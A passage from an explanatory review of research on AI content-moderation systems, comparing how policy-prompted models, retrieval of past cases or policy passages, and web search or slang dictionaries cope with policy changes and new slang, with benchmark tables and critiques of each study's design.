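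| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |
| Ethos, an outside hate speech benchmark | 84% | 84% |

The first five tests somewhat favour CoPE because their policies, though new to the model, were variations on the ones it was trained on, and the labels came from the same process. On Ethos, CoPE tied with GPT-4o. Llama Guard 3, which has a fixed list of harms, scored 83% there but did much worse on the company's own tests. The evidence that CoPE can follow an unfamiliar policy is promising, but it comes mostly from policies by the same writers as the training policies.

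In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to guard models, which check conversations with chatbots. They report that their models were competitive with much slower frontier reasoning models at enforcing user-written rules.

None of this training updates a model's vocabulary. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately avoided policies that require information from outside the text. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from a model whose stated cutoff was more than a year before the release. If a post contains an insult that appeared after that cutoff, gpt-oss-safeguard may miss the violation even if it interprets the rule against insults correctly, unless the policy explains the word or the context makes its meaning clear.

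### Changes in the wording of a policy

Reformatting a written rule from a paragraph into bullet points should not change a moderation model's verdicts, but adding a condition to the rule should change some of them. For example, the broadest definition in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) covers malevolent content about any group or individual, while the next adds that the content must be motivated by characteristics attributed to a group. An insult about a politician's incompetence fits the first definition but not the second.

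Palla and colleagues tested changes to a policy's wording and format that should not affect a model's accuracy. They gave GPT-4o-mini the policy and 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists, then rewrote the policy in several ways while trying to preserve its meaning. Accuracy was highest with the version that used sections and bullet points and lowest with the wordiest version. Accuracy also changed when they supplied the policy in a data format such as JSON instead of plain text.

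Two versions of the prompt, one with altered punctuation and one more concise, were both about 79% accurate, but they gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. In principle, two prompts that are each right 79% of the time could disagree on as many as 42% of cases. A platform that checked only overall accuracy would not notice that a harmless edit had changed what some users were allowed to post.

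This makes small effects in rule experiments hard to interpret. For instance, the .03 gain for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ChineseHarm-Bench could depend partly on how Liu and colleagues phrased and arranged their rules. Testing several versions of the rules with the same meaning would show how much of a gain comes from the information itself.

Palla and colleagues also expanded the policy in stages, adding facts and examples as platforms do over time. Average accuracy rose, but the effect varied by category, much as it did on ChineseHarm-Bench. When a platform adds a rule about one type of violation, it therefore needs to recheck the others.

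Current models may give more consistent verdicts than GPT-4o-mini. In the Bluesky experiment, each model kept 95% to 96% of its verdicts when the researchers varied the amount of policy text. But less than 3% of the random posts in that experiment were violations, so a change in even 4% of verdicts could more than double the number of posts a platform removes.

### Policies that conflict with a model's idea of harm

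Models have more trouble with policies that permit something they normally treat as harmful. Across the 95 Reddit communities that Kumar and colleagues studied, only 13% of GPT-3.5's errors were false alarms. In one community for sharing pornographic images, the figure was 68%, partly because the model flagged sexual comments that the community welcomed. A similar problem appeared in the experiment with invented rules described earlier, where models reacted to general insults that the rules for e-sports chat allowed.

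Training a model to detect harm can make this worse. Majumdar and colleagues compared two such models with the general models their developers had started from. Llama Guard 4 has its own list of harms, while Shieldstral is supposed to adapt to different policies. These are the results on the random Bluesky posts:

| Model | Policy in the prompt | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
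| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | .09 | .42 | .14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | .16 | .50 | .24 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 6.7% | .30 | .83 | .44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | .07 | .96 | .13 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 9.7% | .22 | .88 | .35 |

Giving Llama Guard 4 the Bluesky policy helped, but it still did worse than ordinary Llama 4 with the same policy. Shieldstral caught nearly every violation but flagged a third of all posts. Training a model to follow different policies, as Shieldstral's developers did, therefore doesn't guarantee good results on a real platform. The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE, which accept only text and might do better.

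*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs the same image with two policies, one that permits it and one that forbids it, so a model can get both answers right only by following the policy. In its examples on violence, hate and self-harm, existing models often relied on a general idea of what is unsafe instead. The same design would work well for text posts, though models may handle text differently from images.

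Models can also be biased toward removing too little. Under the harassment policies written for CoPE, GPT-4o caught only 17% of violations and produced no false positives. It apparently applied a narrower definition of harassment than the one in the policies.

These failures matter for platforms that rely on the prompt to keep up with new rules. Majumdar and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how a revised policy affects models' decisions in practice, and *Case as Judge*, the paper that introduced CaseLaw, warns that even minor rewording can change verdicts on the same content. An exemption like the one Meta added in 2025 is probably among the harder revisions to enforce through the prompt, because the model must allow statements that much of its training would lead it to flag. Before relying on one, a platform could run the old and new policies on posts the exemption covers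 and on similar posts it doesn't, to check that verdicts change only for the covered posts.

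## Experiments that retrieve past cases or policy passages

Retrieval can give a system moderators' decisions on similar posts, which may make an exemption like Meta's easier to enforce. It can also select the few passages of a long policy that apply to a post, so that each prompt doesn't have to include all the rules. Three systems show the main ways of doing this.

| System | What it stores | What makes the final decision | How a platform updates it |
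| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class-RAG (Meta, October 2024) | Labelled safe and unsafe examples | A fine-tuned language model that reads four examples | Add or relabel examples |
| Contextual Policy Engine (Contextual AI, August 2025) | Passages of a written policy | A language model that reads the relevant passages | Edit the policy |
| CaseLaw (Xiaohongshu, November 2026) | Past posts with moderators' labels | A vote among the closest cases | Add or relabel cases |

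All three are meant to let a platform change verdicts without retraining a model. The evidence that they can do this is uneven, and far more of it concerns changes in policy or subject than new words.

### How a post finds its matches

Retrieval relies on an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The system computes vectors for all the stored items in advance. When a new post arrives, it does the following:

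1. It converts the post into a vector with the same embedding model.
2. It measures how close that vector is to each stored one.
3. It takes the k closest items. Class-RAG normally uses four and CaseLaw 16.
4. It gives those items to a language model along with the post, or counts their labels.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, with two numbers per vector, a post at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a case at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 to a case at (−0.6, 0.8). Class-RAG uses the straight-line distance between vectors instead.

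### Labelled examples for a fine-tuned model

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested their system, *Class-RAG*, on prompts for image generators, not social media posts. Its library held 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe prompts, each with a short explanation written by a larger model. For each new prompt, the system retrieved the two closest safe and two closest unsafe examples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuned to use such examples, then estimated the probability that the prompt was unsafe.

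The main baseline was the same Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval. The researchers compared the two by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a classifier's average precision across all levels of recall. The area is 1 when the classifier scores every unsafe prompt higher than every safe one.

Both models scored 1.000 on test prompts from CoPro, the dataset that supplied their training data, so this test was too easy to separate them. Chen and colleagues then disguised the prompts in eight ways, including typos, extra spaces and look-alike characters. Averaged over the original and disguised versions, Class-RAG scored .938 and the baseline .908. On a second set of prompts, chosen to differ more from the training data, the gap was smaller, with Class-RAG at .920 and the baseline at .915.

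Retrieval helped much more on I2P++, a collection unlike the training data. With only its original library, Class-RAG scored .229 on the undisguised prompts, not far above the .16 or so that random guessing would get. Adding 1,691 examples from the same collection and a similar one raised the score to .791 without retraining. These are the averages over original and disguised prompts for libraries of different sizes:

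| Examples added | Score on I2P++ |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | .235 |
| 212 | .501 |
| 425 | .554 |
| 850 | .577 |
| 1,691 | .677 |

The first 212 examples produced more than half of the gain, which is encouraging for platforms that have to label examples of a new problem quickly. But the unsafe texts in I2P++ are all prompts for image generators and the safe ones are all captions of photographs, so the added examples may have helped the model recognize a text's source more than whether it was harmful. Chen and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the baseline on the added examples, so the test can't show whether retrieving them works better than training on them.

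The main advantage of retrieval is speed. Chen and colleagues estimate that a change to the library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's advertising system also retrieves examples to act on new kinds of violation within days.

A further experiment suggests that such updates are better at making the model stricter than at making it more lenient. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the original library and removed the explanations. The model changed its verdict from safe to unsafe on 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe on only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. A library like this could therefore help a platform ban something quickly, but it would be much less useful for introducing an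 exemption.

### Policy passages and a change in protected groups

In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) retrieve rules instead of examples. Their Contextual Policy Engine divides a hate speech policy into passages, searches for those relevant to a post and ranks the results. A language model based on Llama 3.3 then judges whether the post violates the policy and explains its decision. The researchers work for Contextual AI, the company that offers the system.

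On the 3,728 short test sentences in HateCheck, the engine had an F1 of .988. OpenAI's moderation tool scored .996 when the researchers counted only its hate categories and .925 when they counted all its harm categories. Llama Guard 3 and Perspective did less well.

In the more relevant experiments, the researchers changed the policy. They used HateCheck's templates to write 1,380 sentences about Trump voters, homeless people and furries (people who identify with animal characters). They then added the three groups to the engine's list of protected groups and left the other systems unchanged.

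| System | Received the new list? | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual Policy Engine | Yes | .972 |
| OpenAI, all categories | No | .968 |
| OpenAI, hate categories only | No | .923 |
| Perspective, all categories | No | .771 |
| Llama Guard 3, all categories | No | .597 |

This is weak evidence that the edit worked. OpenAI's tool did almost as well without the new list, and a program that flagged every sentence would score .87, because 77% of the sentences were hateful. Willats and colleagues don't report how the engine handled these sentences before they edited its policy.

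Removing groups from the list gave a clearer result. With all three groups listed, the engine caught between 94% and 99% of the attacks on each. When the researchers took one group off, it allowed at least 96% of the attacks on that group. The model evidently followed the list even when the sentence was plainly abusive. Class-RAG's reversed library mostly failed to produce this kind of exemption.

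The edits also affected detection of attacks on a group that was still protected. The engine had caught 94% of the attacks on Trump voters, but this fell to 86% when furries lost protection and 85% when homeless people did. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy caused the drop. A platform that exempts one group needs to recheck posts about the others.

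These results don't show that retrieval was necessary, because the researchers didn't test the same model with the whole policy in its prompt. Retrieval should matter more when a policy is too long to fit comfortably in the prompt, though a search can miss the passage needed to decide the case.

### Whether models follow the cases they read

Adding cases to the written rules doesn't help every model. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave two models, Jev and Laya, a full set of rules, with and without the five most similar past cases. Both models return a choice or a probability instead of generated text. An answer counted as correct only if it named the exact rule the post broke or correctly found no violation.

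| Test | Jev, rules only / with cases | Laya, rules only / with cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% / 65.1% | 38.1% / 36.7% |
| Wider Reddit test set | 48.4% / 53.6% | 35.8% / 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% / 51.6% | 6.2% / 15.5% |

Half of the Reddit comments broke no rule, so a program that never found a violation would score 50% on the first two tests. Jev's 53.6% is therefore a poor result even with the cases.

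Jev scored 52.5% on Facebook's policy with cases alone, even though arbitrary codes had replaced the names of the rules. The task was easier because Jev could choose only among the codes on the retrieved cases and "no rules broken". Still, the result suggests that past decisions can convey much of a policy without its text.

Laya often flagged more posts when given retrieved cases. On a set of tweets labelled for offensive language, retrieving cases lowered its accuracy from 74.5% to 52.9% but raised Jev's from 69.7% to 74.0%. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), similar examples improved toxicity detection in only one of four models, GPT-4o. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found unstable results, especially for a Llama model, when the retrieved examples were not balanced between labels. Class-RAG avoids this imbalance by always retrieving two examples of each label.

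The closest test of relabelling comes from outside moderation. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models decide refund and claim requests under written policies. They selected requests on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had wavered and showed the models three near-copies of each, with recorded decisions. On paraphrases of real policies, changing those decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33, with the rules and requests unchanged.

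In another run, relabelling near-copies changed DeepSeek's approval rate by 43 points, but relabelling cases based on a different request under the same policy changed it by 9. If moderation models behave similarly, new labels will mainly affect posts that closely resemble a stored case.

Yao and colleagues also found that the facts of the cases and their labels had opposite effects on verdicts. When the cases had no recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often when shown cases that deserved approval than when shown cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the requests looked weaker by comparison. A stored example of clearly acceptable speech could likewise make a borderline post look worse, so a platform should check how its cases affect verdicts before relying on them.

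Even harmless background text can change a safety verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety models by adding Wikipedia passages to harmful requests for chatbots. The models changed their verdicts on about 11% of the requests on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. The passages were part of the text under review. A moderation system can instead mark retrieved text as reference material, which may reduce the problem.

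### A vote among past cases

CaseLaw avoids some of these difficulties by making the final decision by counting labels. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) had already classified memes by a similarity-weighted vote of similar memes, so that developers could extend the database without retraining. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) used the same kind of vote for memes from outside its model's training domain. According to *VLM as Policy* (2025), the video platform Kuaishou also bases its policy on past cases, but it still trains its model at each update.

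CaseLaw first uses NoteCap, its trained description model, to record a post's topic, style of expression and central claim in a fixed format. An embedding model converts that description into a vector, and the system finds the 16 closest cases. Each case i has a label yᵢ, a similarity sᵢ to the new post and its own threshold τᵢ. It counts toward the verdict only if it is similar enough:

votes for label y = Σ 1[sᵢ ≥ τᵢ and yᵢ = y]

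The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and the method chooses the label with the most votes. Lu and colleagues set the thresholds using a separate batch of labelled posts. A case whose risk is only implied gets a higher threshold, because a loose match to it is more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose a platform has just exempted factual statements about one person that don't generalize to men or women as a group. A woman then writes that her ex-husband hid money from her during their divorce, and the system retrieves five past cases.

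| Invented case | Similarity | Threshold | Counts? | Old label | New label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A husband who ran up secret debts | .91 | .80 | Yes | Medium risk | Safe |
| An ex-wife who sold the family car | .88 | .82 | Yes | Medium risk | Safe |
| "My ex lied, like all men" | .86 | .78 | Yes | Medium risk | Medium risk |
| Advice on dividing savings fairly | .84 | .80 | Yes | Safe | Safe |
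| A sarcastic post about greedy husbands | .83 | .90 | No | High risk | High risk |

Under the old labels, "medium risk" wins by three votes to one. Once moderators relabel the first two cases, "safe" wins three to one. The post, its vector and the similarities don't change, and no model has to interpret the exemption.

The vote still depends heavily on how good the descriptions are. On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, the system caught 64.6% of the unsafe ones when Lu and colleagues gave the embedding model the original posts and 85.2% when they gave it NoteCap's descriptions.

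### CaseLaw after a change of policy

The policy-change test uses the 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts described earlier, 10,000 of which received a new label when experts added four exemptions to the policy. The exemptions cover legal information, facts about individuals, constructive views about relations between men and women, and non-hostile emotion, such as frustration at not finding a partner. The researchers used 40,000 posts for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

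The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four risk levels. "Fixed examples" means a general model that retrieves from the same initial library as CaseLaw but keeps the old labels. The last column gives the estimated recall each system would have after the change if it gave the same verdicts as before.

| System | Before, precision / recall | After, precision / recall | Recall if verdicts stayed the same |
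| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 | 67–70 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 | 63–67 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 | 61–66 |
| Fixed examples | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 | 52–59 |

The estimate assumes that the change affected a fifth of the test posts and that those posts had been no easier or harder to classify than the rest. For Class-RAG, correct verdicts on the other four-fifths would contribute 0.8 × 78.6 = 63 points. Some verdicts that were wrong under the old policy could become right under the new one, which would add at most four points. The ranges are approximate because the estimate treats average recall as overall accuracy.

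CaseLaw did much better than it would have with its old verdicts. Lu and colleagues don't report scores for the relabelled posts separately, but if CaseLaw stayed as accurate as before on the unaffected posts, it must have judged about 78% of the relabelled ones correctly. This is good evidence that new labels in the library changed most of the verdicts they were supposed to change.

The comparison with the other systems is much less convincing. Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model scored about what they would have if they had not been changed. *Case as Judge* states that CaseLaw received the new labels and the fixed examples did not, but it doesn't state, in the main text or the appendices, whether the researchers updated Class-RAG's library or retrained the fine-tuned model.

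If they did neither, the test compares an updated system with outdated ones. Class-RAG also has an editable library, so a fair comparison would give it the same new labels. If they did update it, Class-RAG may have applied the exemptions poorly for the reason Chen and colleagues found, since all four exemptions lower a post's risk level. The published numbers are consistent with both explanations.

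Retraining the fine-tuned model on the revised posts would show how much accuracy a platform loses or gains by using a vote instead. Timing the retraining would show how much time the platform saves by avoiding it.

Lu and colleagues built both CaseLaw and the benchmark, and CaseLaw benefited, through NoteCap, from 100,000 annotated posts. Independent researchers could check the result with the public dataset, ideally giving every system the same descriptions and revised labels. CaseLaw was already ahead before the policy changed, and it beat Class-RAG on CoPro by 90% to 85% in average precision, but that advantage concerns general accuracy rather than adaptation.

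### How much relabelling an update needs

CaseLaw's largest library contained all 40,000 training posts. If the main test used that library, as the similar scores suggest, about 8,000 stored cases needed new labels. Relabeling them would take 133 hours at one minute per case, or less than a day if split among the 20 moderators who annotated the collection. It would take months at the rate Meta reports for its expert reviewers, which is a few hundred labels a week.

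On a live platform, moderators would also have to find the affected cases. Lu and colleagues propose searching the library with example posts and keywords, then having moderators inspect the results. The moderators would have to read more than 8,000 cases, because some results would not qualify for an exemption. The experiment didn't test how many cases such a search would miss, because experts had already labelled every post under both policies.

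Cases that moderators miss still count in the vote with their labels from the old policy. Yao and colleagues studied a similar problem by reversing a quarter of the stored decisions in their library of refund and claim requests. DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the wrong labels by about 18 points when the researchers reversed cases at random, and by 40 points when they reversed the cases that the search ranked highest. Missed exemptions would probably cluster in the same way, since a search that overlooks one unusual wording is likely to overlook others like it. CaseLaw's vote might be more or less sensitive to such errors than a model given the cases as input.

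A smaller case library would need less relabelling but would make CaseLaw less accurate. With other settings held constant, its macro-F1 was 64.0 with 1,000 cases, 72.3 with 5,000, 78.4 with 20,000 and 83.8 with 40,000.

An unbalanced mix of cases also hurt performance. Macro-F1 dropped from 83.8 to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. A library copied directly from ordinary traffic would usually be even less balanced, because most posts break no rule. Moderators therefore have to select cases as well as label them. A broad exemption can also upset the balance by moving many cases to a lower risk level at once.

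### New words and posts with no close match

The policy-change test shows adaptation to new rules but doesn't test adaptation to new language. The posts stayed the same, so neither NoteCap nor the embedding model had to process posts with new language.

A new word can cause errors in the embedding model as well as in NoteCap. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) notes that embedding models struggle with jargon and other terms rare in their training data. Context may help, as Kim and colleagues found with Korean neologisms, but a post that is mostly one unfamiliar insult has little context.

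A labelled example of the insult may closely match later posts that use it, but it counts as only one vote. If six older cases also pass their thresholds and are labelled "safe", moderators would need seven examples of the insult to outvote them. Lu and colleagues warn against filling a library with near-copies, because macro-F1 fell to 69.5 when three-quarters of the cases had a close duplicate. A platform would therefore have to find several different posts that use the new word, which is hard in the first days after it appears.

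If no stored case is similar enough to vote, CaseLaw refers the post to a human reviewer. This is scored as a missed post, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often it happened. Class-RAG has no such cutoff and always uses the four closest examples, however distant they are. This can be worse than using none. On I2P++, Class-RAG averaged .235 with examples from its original library and .303 without examples, even though it had always been trained with them.

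Referring a post to a person works only if the system detects that no past case is a good match. The embedding model might place "what a gammon" close enough to harmless remarks about food to pass those cases' thresholds. CaseLaw would then label the post safe, and no reviewer would see it unless someone reported it.

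## Experiments that let the model search the web

A web search could explain an insult like "gammon" before anyone at the platform has labelled a post that uses it, but the model first has to identify the word as one to look up. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with SeTox, a small model trained to search for doubtful Chinese terms before judging a sentence. Searching improved its judgments on terms the original model couldn't explain, but most of the improvement came from the training.

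### How SeTox works

The researchers first compiled a lexicon of 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have a toxic use. For instance, "Android" can mean a person of low status, "failed art students" alludes to Hitler, and "open the box" means exposing someone's private information. They collected candidates from websites that catalogue internet slang, from existing datasets of toxic Chinese and from comments on the social network Weibo. Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, then used the top nine Google results for each candidate to classify whether it had a toxic use. The researchers and their colleagues checked the accepted terms in two rounds.

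Qwen3-Max also wrote an example sentence for each term. Its instructions were to convey the toxic meaning through the term alone, without other insults or a hostile tone, so a model that doesn't know the term has few other clues that the sentence is toxic.

Of these sentences, 484 went into the training set and 490 into the test set. These add up to 974, so no term seems to appear in both. The training set of 1,595 sentences also included 511 with harmless new terms, such as "yyds" ("forever the best"), and 600 ordinary sentences, half of them toxic. For each sentence with a new term, the researchers supplied the term to look up, the search results and an explanation of the verdict. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on this material.

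When SeTox receives a sentence, it searches the web for any term whose meaning seems unclear, reads the results, and gives a verdict with an explanation. It can judge ordinary sentences without searching.

In one example, a sentence used "spring mountain philosophy", a phrase that arose from China's televised Spring Festival Gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme against the common interest. The base model invented a meaning for the phrase and judged the sentence safe, while SeTox found the real meaning and flagged it. Cui and colleagues give the base model's cutoff as October 2023. Outdated knowledge would explain the error if that date is right, but Kim and colleagues found no published cutoff for Qwen2.5-7B, which came out seven months after the gala.

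### How much the searching adds

Cui and colleagues asked the base model to explain each term, and human annotators marked the term as known or unknown according to the answer. The published percentages imply that 254 of the toxic test sentences used known terms and 236 used unknown ones. These are the shares that each version detected:

| Version | Known terms | Unknown terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
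| Base model | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Trained, without search | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Trained, with search | 91.7% | 94.1% |

On unknown terms, training added about 33 points (roughly 77 sentences) and search added another 9 (roughly 21 sentences). On known terms, search added only 1 point. This difference is good evidence that the search results supplied missing knowledge, because if the gain came only from having extra text in the prompt, search would have helped with both groups.

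The gain from training is harder to interpret. The model hadn't seen the test terms, so it couldn't have memorized their meanings. It may have learned to flag a harmless-looking word that doesn't fit its sentence. One test sentence used a Chinese phrase that literally means "ice deep underground" and sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill". The version without search flagged the sentence correctly but explained the phrase as an insult for someone emotionally detached. This counts as a success in the detection rate, but a user appealing the decision would get the wrong explanation.

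Some of the gain may come from the model flagging more sentences overall, including harmless ones. Cui and colleagues don't report false alarms for the version without search, so their results don't rule this out. The prompts may also explain some of the gain, because SeTox's prompt warns that a text may contain internet slang and the base model's prompt doesn't. Qwen3-Max wrote example sentences for both training and testing, so the model could also have learned to recognize Qwen3-Max's style.

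The experiment did not test search without training, so the 9 points measure what search adds to a model already trained to be suspicious. Search might add more to an untrained model, or less if that model rarely identified which terms to look up.

### Newer models without search

Cui and colleagues also tested several general models without search. The table lists them in rough order of release, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Gemini 3 Flash preview in December 2025. "Known" and "unknown" still refer to what Qwen2.5-7B could and could not explain.

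| Model | Known terms | Unknown terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 92.1% | 91.5% |

Gemini almost matched SeTox without searching the web. On the unknown terms, Gemini detected 216 toxic sentences and SeTox detected 222. Over the whole test of 624 sentences, SeTox classified seven more correctly, which is about the difference between the best and worst of SeTox's three runs. For terms like these, switching to a newer model can work nearly as well as training an older one to search. SeTox has the advantage of using a small model, which matters to a platform that has to check every post.

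Cui and colleagues take the rise across releases as a sign that more recent knowledge improves detection. The rise fits the argument about old training data, but the models also differ in size. Qwen2.5-72B is from the same generation as the base model but about ten times larger, and its detection rate was 21 points higher than the base model's for unknown terms and 10 points higher for known ones. Qwen3-8B, which is newer but still small, gained 19 and 11 points. Greater size therefore helped about as much as a later release.

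The larger gains on unknown terms don't show whether the training cutoff matters either. These are defined as the terms Qwen2.5-7B failed to explain, so almost any other model should improve more on them, whatever its cutoff. Isolating the effect of the cutoff would require sorting the terms by when they became toxic.

GPT-4o judged 93% of ordinary Chinese sentences correctly, as well as nearly every other model did, but it missed over 40% of the toxic sentences, even among those whose term the small Qwen model could explain. It seems to be weak on Chinese slang in general, so a later training cutoff alone might not fix the problem.

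### Terms that search can already explain

The test favours search because a term entered the lexicon only if Google's results already showed a toxic use, and SeTox then looked up the same terms on Google. If people had started using a word as an insult but nobody had explained it, the selection process would probably have left it out as harmless. A real system that searched for such a word might find only its innocent meaning and become more confident in a wrong verdict. SeTox's 94% is probably close to the best that search can do.

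The "unknown" label also depends on whether Qwen2.5-7B could explain a term, not on the term's age. An old but rare term can therefore be labelled unknown, and a recent one known if the model worked out its meaning. Apart from "spring mountain philosophy", the published results include little information about how recent the terms are. They show that search helps with terms a model doesn't know, but they can't show how often the training cutoff is the reason it doesn't know them.

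### False alarms and remaining errors

The test included 134 harmless sentences. SeTox's published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged only two of them, while Gemini flagged four.

This is encouraging, but most of the harmless sentences appear to contain harmless new terms like "yyds". A harder case is a term from the toxic lexicon used in its ordinary sense, such as "Android" in a post about phones. Cui and colleagues show one such sentence, which SeTox handled correctly, but don't report results on a larger set. Confusing the two senses can produce many false positives. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier research in which keyword matching had a false-positive rate as high as 76%. Search may cause the same mistake by bringing up an insulting meaning that the post doesn't use.

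False alarms also matter more on a real platform, where harmful posts are much rarer than in the test. Nearly four in five test sentences were toxic, while only 2.7% of the random sample of Bluesky posts described earlier were violations. If SeTox kept the same error rates on 1,000 such posts, it would catch about 25 of the 27 violations and wrongly flag about 15 of the 973 harmless posts, for a precision of 0.63. The test included only 134 harmless sentences, so the actual false alarm rate could easily be 5%, which would lower precision to about 0.34.

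SeTox missed 35 toxic sentences, and Cui and colleagues describe three kinds of error:

- **Misread context.** SeTox recognized "the little fairy" as a derogatory term for a woman, but words about acting cute led it to judge the sentence safe.
- **Wrong criteria.** It worked out that "calcium tablets" meant gay films but didn't treat sharing them as a violation. The researchers did, because they considered it illegal.
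- **Wrong search term.** It split a sentence in the wrong place and looked up a meaningless string instead of a swear word.

The model needed a clearer written policy on such posts to avoid the second error. Better search results would not have helped, because it had already found the right meaning.

SeTox chose wrong search terms less often than the example might suggest. It selected a span containing the right term 91% of the time, and exactly the right term 75% of the time. It sometimes reached the correct verdict even when it searched for the wrong thing. Human reviewers checked 100 of its answers and found that 92% faithfully explained the sentence.

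### Web search on recent Korean words

Kim and colleagues tested search on words with known dates. They gave three models their vendors' own search tools and asked them to define Korean neologisms from after their cutoffs. These are the percentages of fully correct definitions for the 46 words that were too recent for all three:

| Model | Word alone | With one example | With web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
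| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 41 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 41 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15 | 17 | 52 |

Search helped far more here than it did with SeTox, probably because the task is different. A model can correctly flag a sentence because a word seems suspicious, but it has to know what the word means to define it. Special training might also have already produced much of the gain, but these models had none.

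Kim and colleagues conclude that search narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Even with search, all three models failed to fully define the same nine of the 46 words. At least one model had defined two of those nine from a single example sentence, so search doesn't always replace seeing a word in use.

All three models did better on these new words with search than on older words without it, so by that comparison search more than closed the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol defined 72% of the new words with search, compared with 57.5% of words from before its cutoff without it. Kim and colleagues didn't test search on the older words, but it would probably help there too, since the models couldn't define many of them from memory.

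Some of the failures may also come from searching too little. For every five words, Claude Sonnet 5 made 5.8 queries on average, GPT-5.6 Sol 3.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only 1.8. Gemini may have skipped words that a search would have explained. A moderation system could require a search for every word missing from a standard vocabulary list, but each post would take longer to check.

The sample is small enough that each word changes the score by about two percentage points, and the result concerns definitions rather than moderation verdicts. In the experiment with invented rules described earlier, search barely improved verdicts, but those texts contained few new words. Search seems most useful when the model can't judge a post because it doesn't know a word in it.

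### Slang dictionaries

A platform could avoid live searches by storing definitions in advance. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built dictionaries of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, with 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry gives the term's harmless and offensive meanings. When a tweet contains a listed term, a language model reads the entry and decides whether the tweet uses the term offensively. A second check looks for attacks on people's identity without using the dictionary. The system flags the tweet if either check finds a problem.

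They tested this on 1,600 tweets that they had relabelled for the purpose. The figures are F1 for the second check alone and then for the full system:

| Model | English | French | Greek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | .84 → .90 | .91 → .93 | .81 → .83 |
| Smaller Llama-based models | .82 → .82 | .67 → .81 | .80 → .84 |

With Claude on English tweets, the dictionary raised recall from .76 to .89 and lowered precision only from .93 to .92. But adding any second check that can flag a tweet will tend to raise recall. As a partial control, Liartis and colleagues added an instruction to look for derogatory terms to the check without the dictionary. This helped slightly but didn't match the full system, so the dictionary's definitions probably helped too.

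The results provide little evidence about new words. The tweets came from existing datasets, and Liartis and colleagues acknowledge that large models already know many common slurs. They argue that the dictionary matters most for rare and emerging terms but didn't score those terms separately. A stored copy of Wiktionary also becomes outdated unless someone keeps updating it.

Word lists handle changes in slang much worse than language models do. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered tweets about opioids to imitate new slang. The recall of a list of drug terms from the US Drug Enforcement Administration fell from at least .95 to .10. Four language models also missed more of the altered tweets, but each still caught over half, with precision of at least .92. Unlike the list, which could only match words it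 already contained, the models could use the rest of the tweet.

### Before anyone has explained the word

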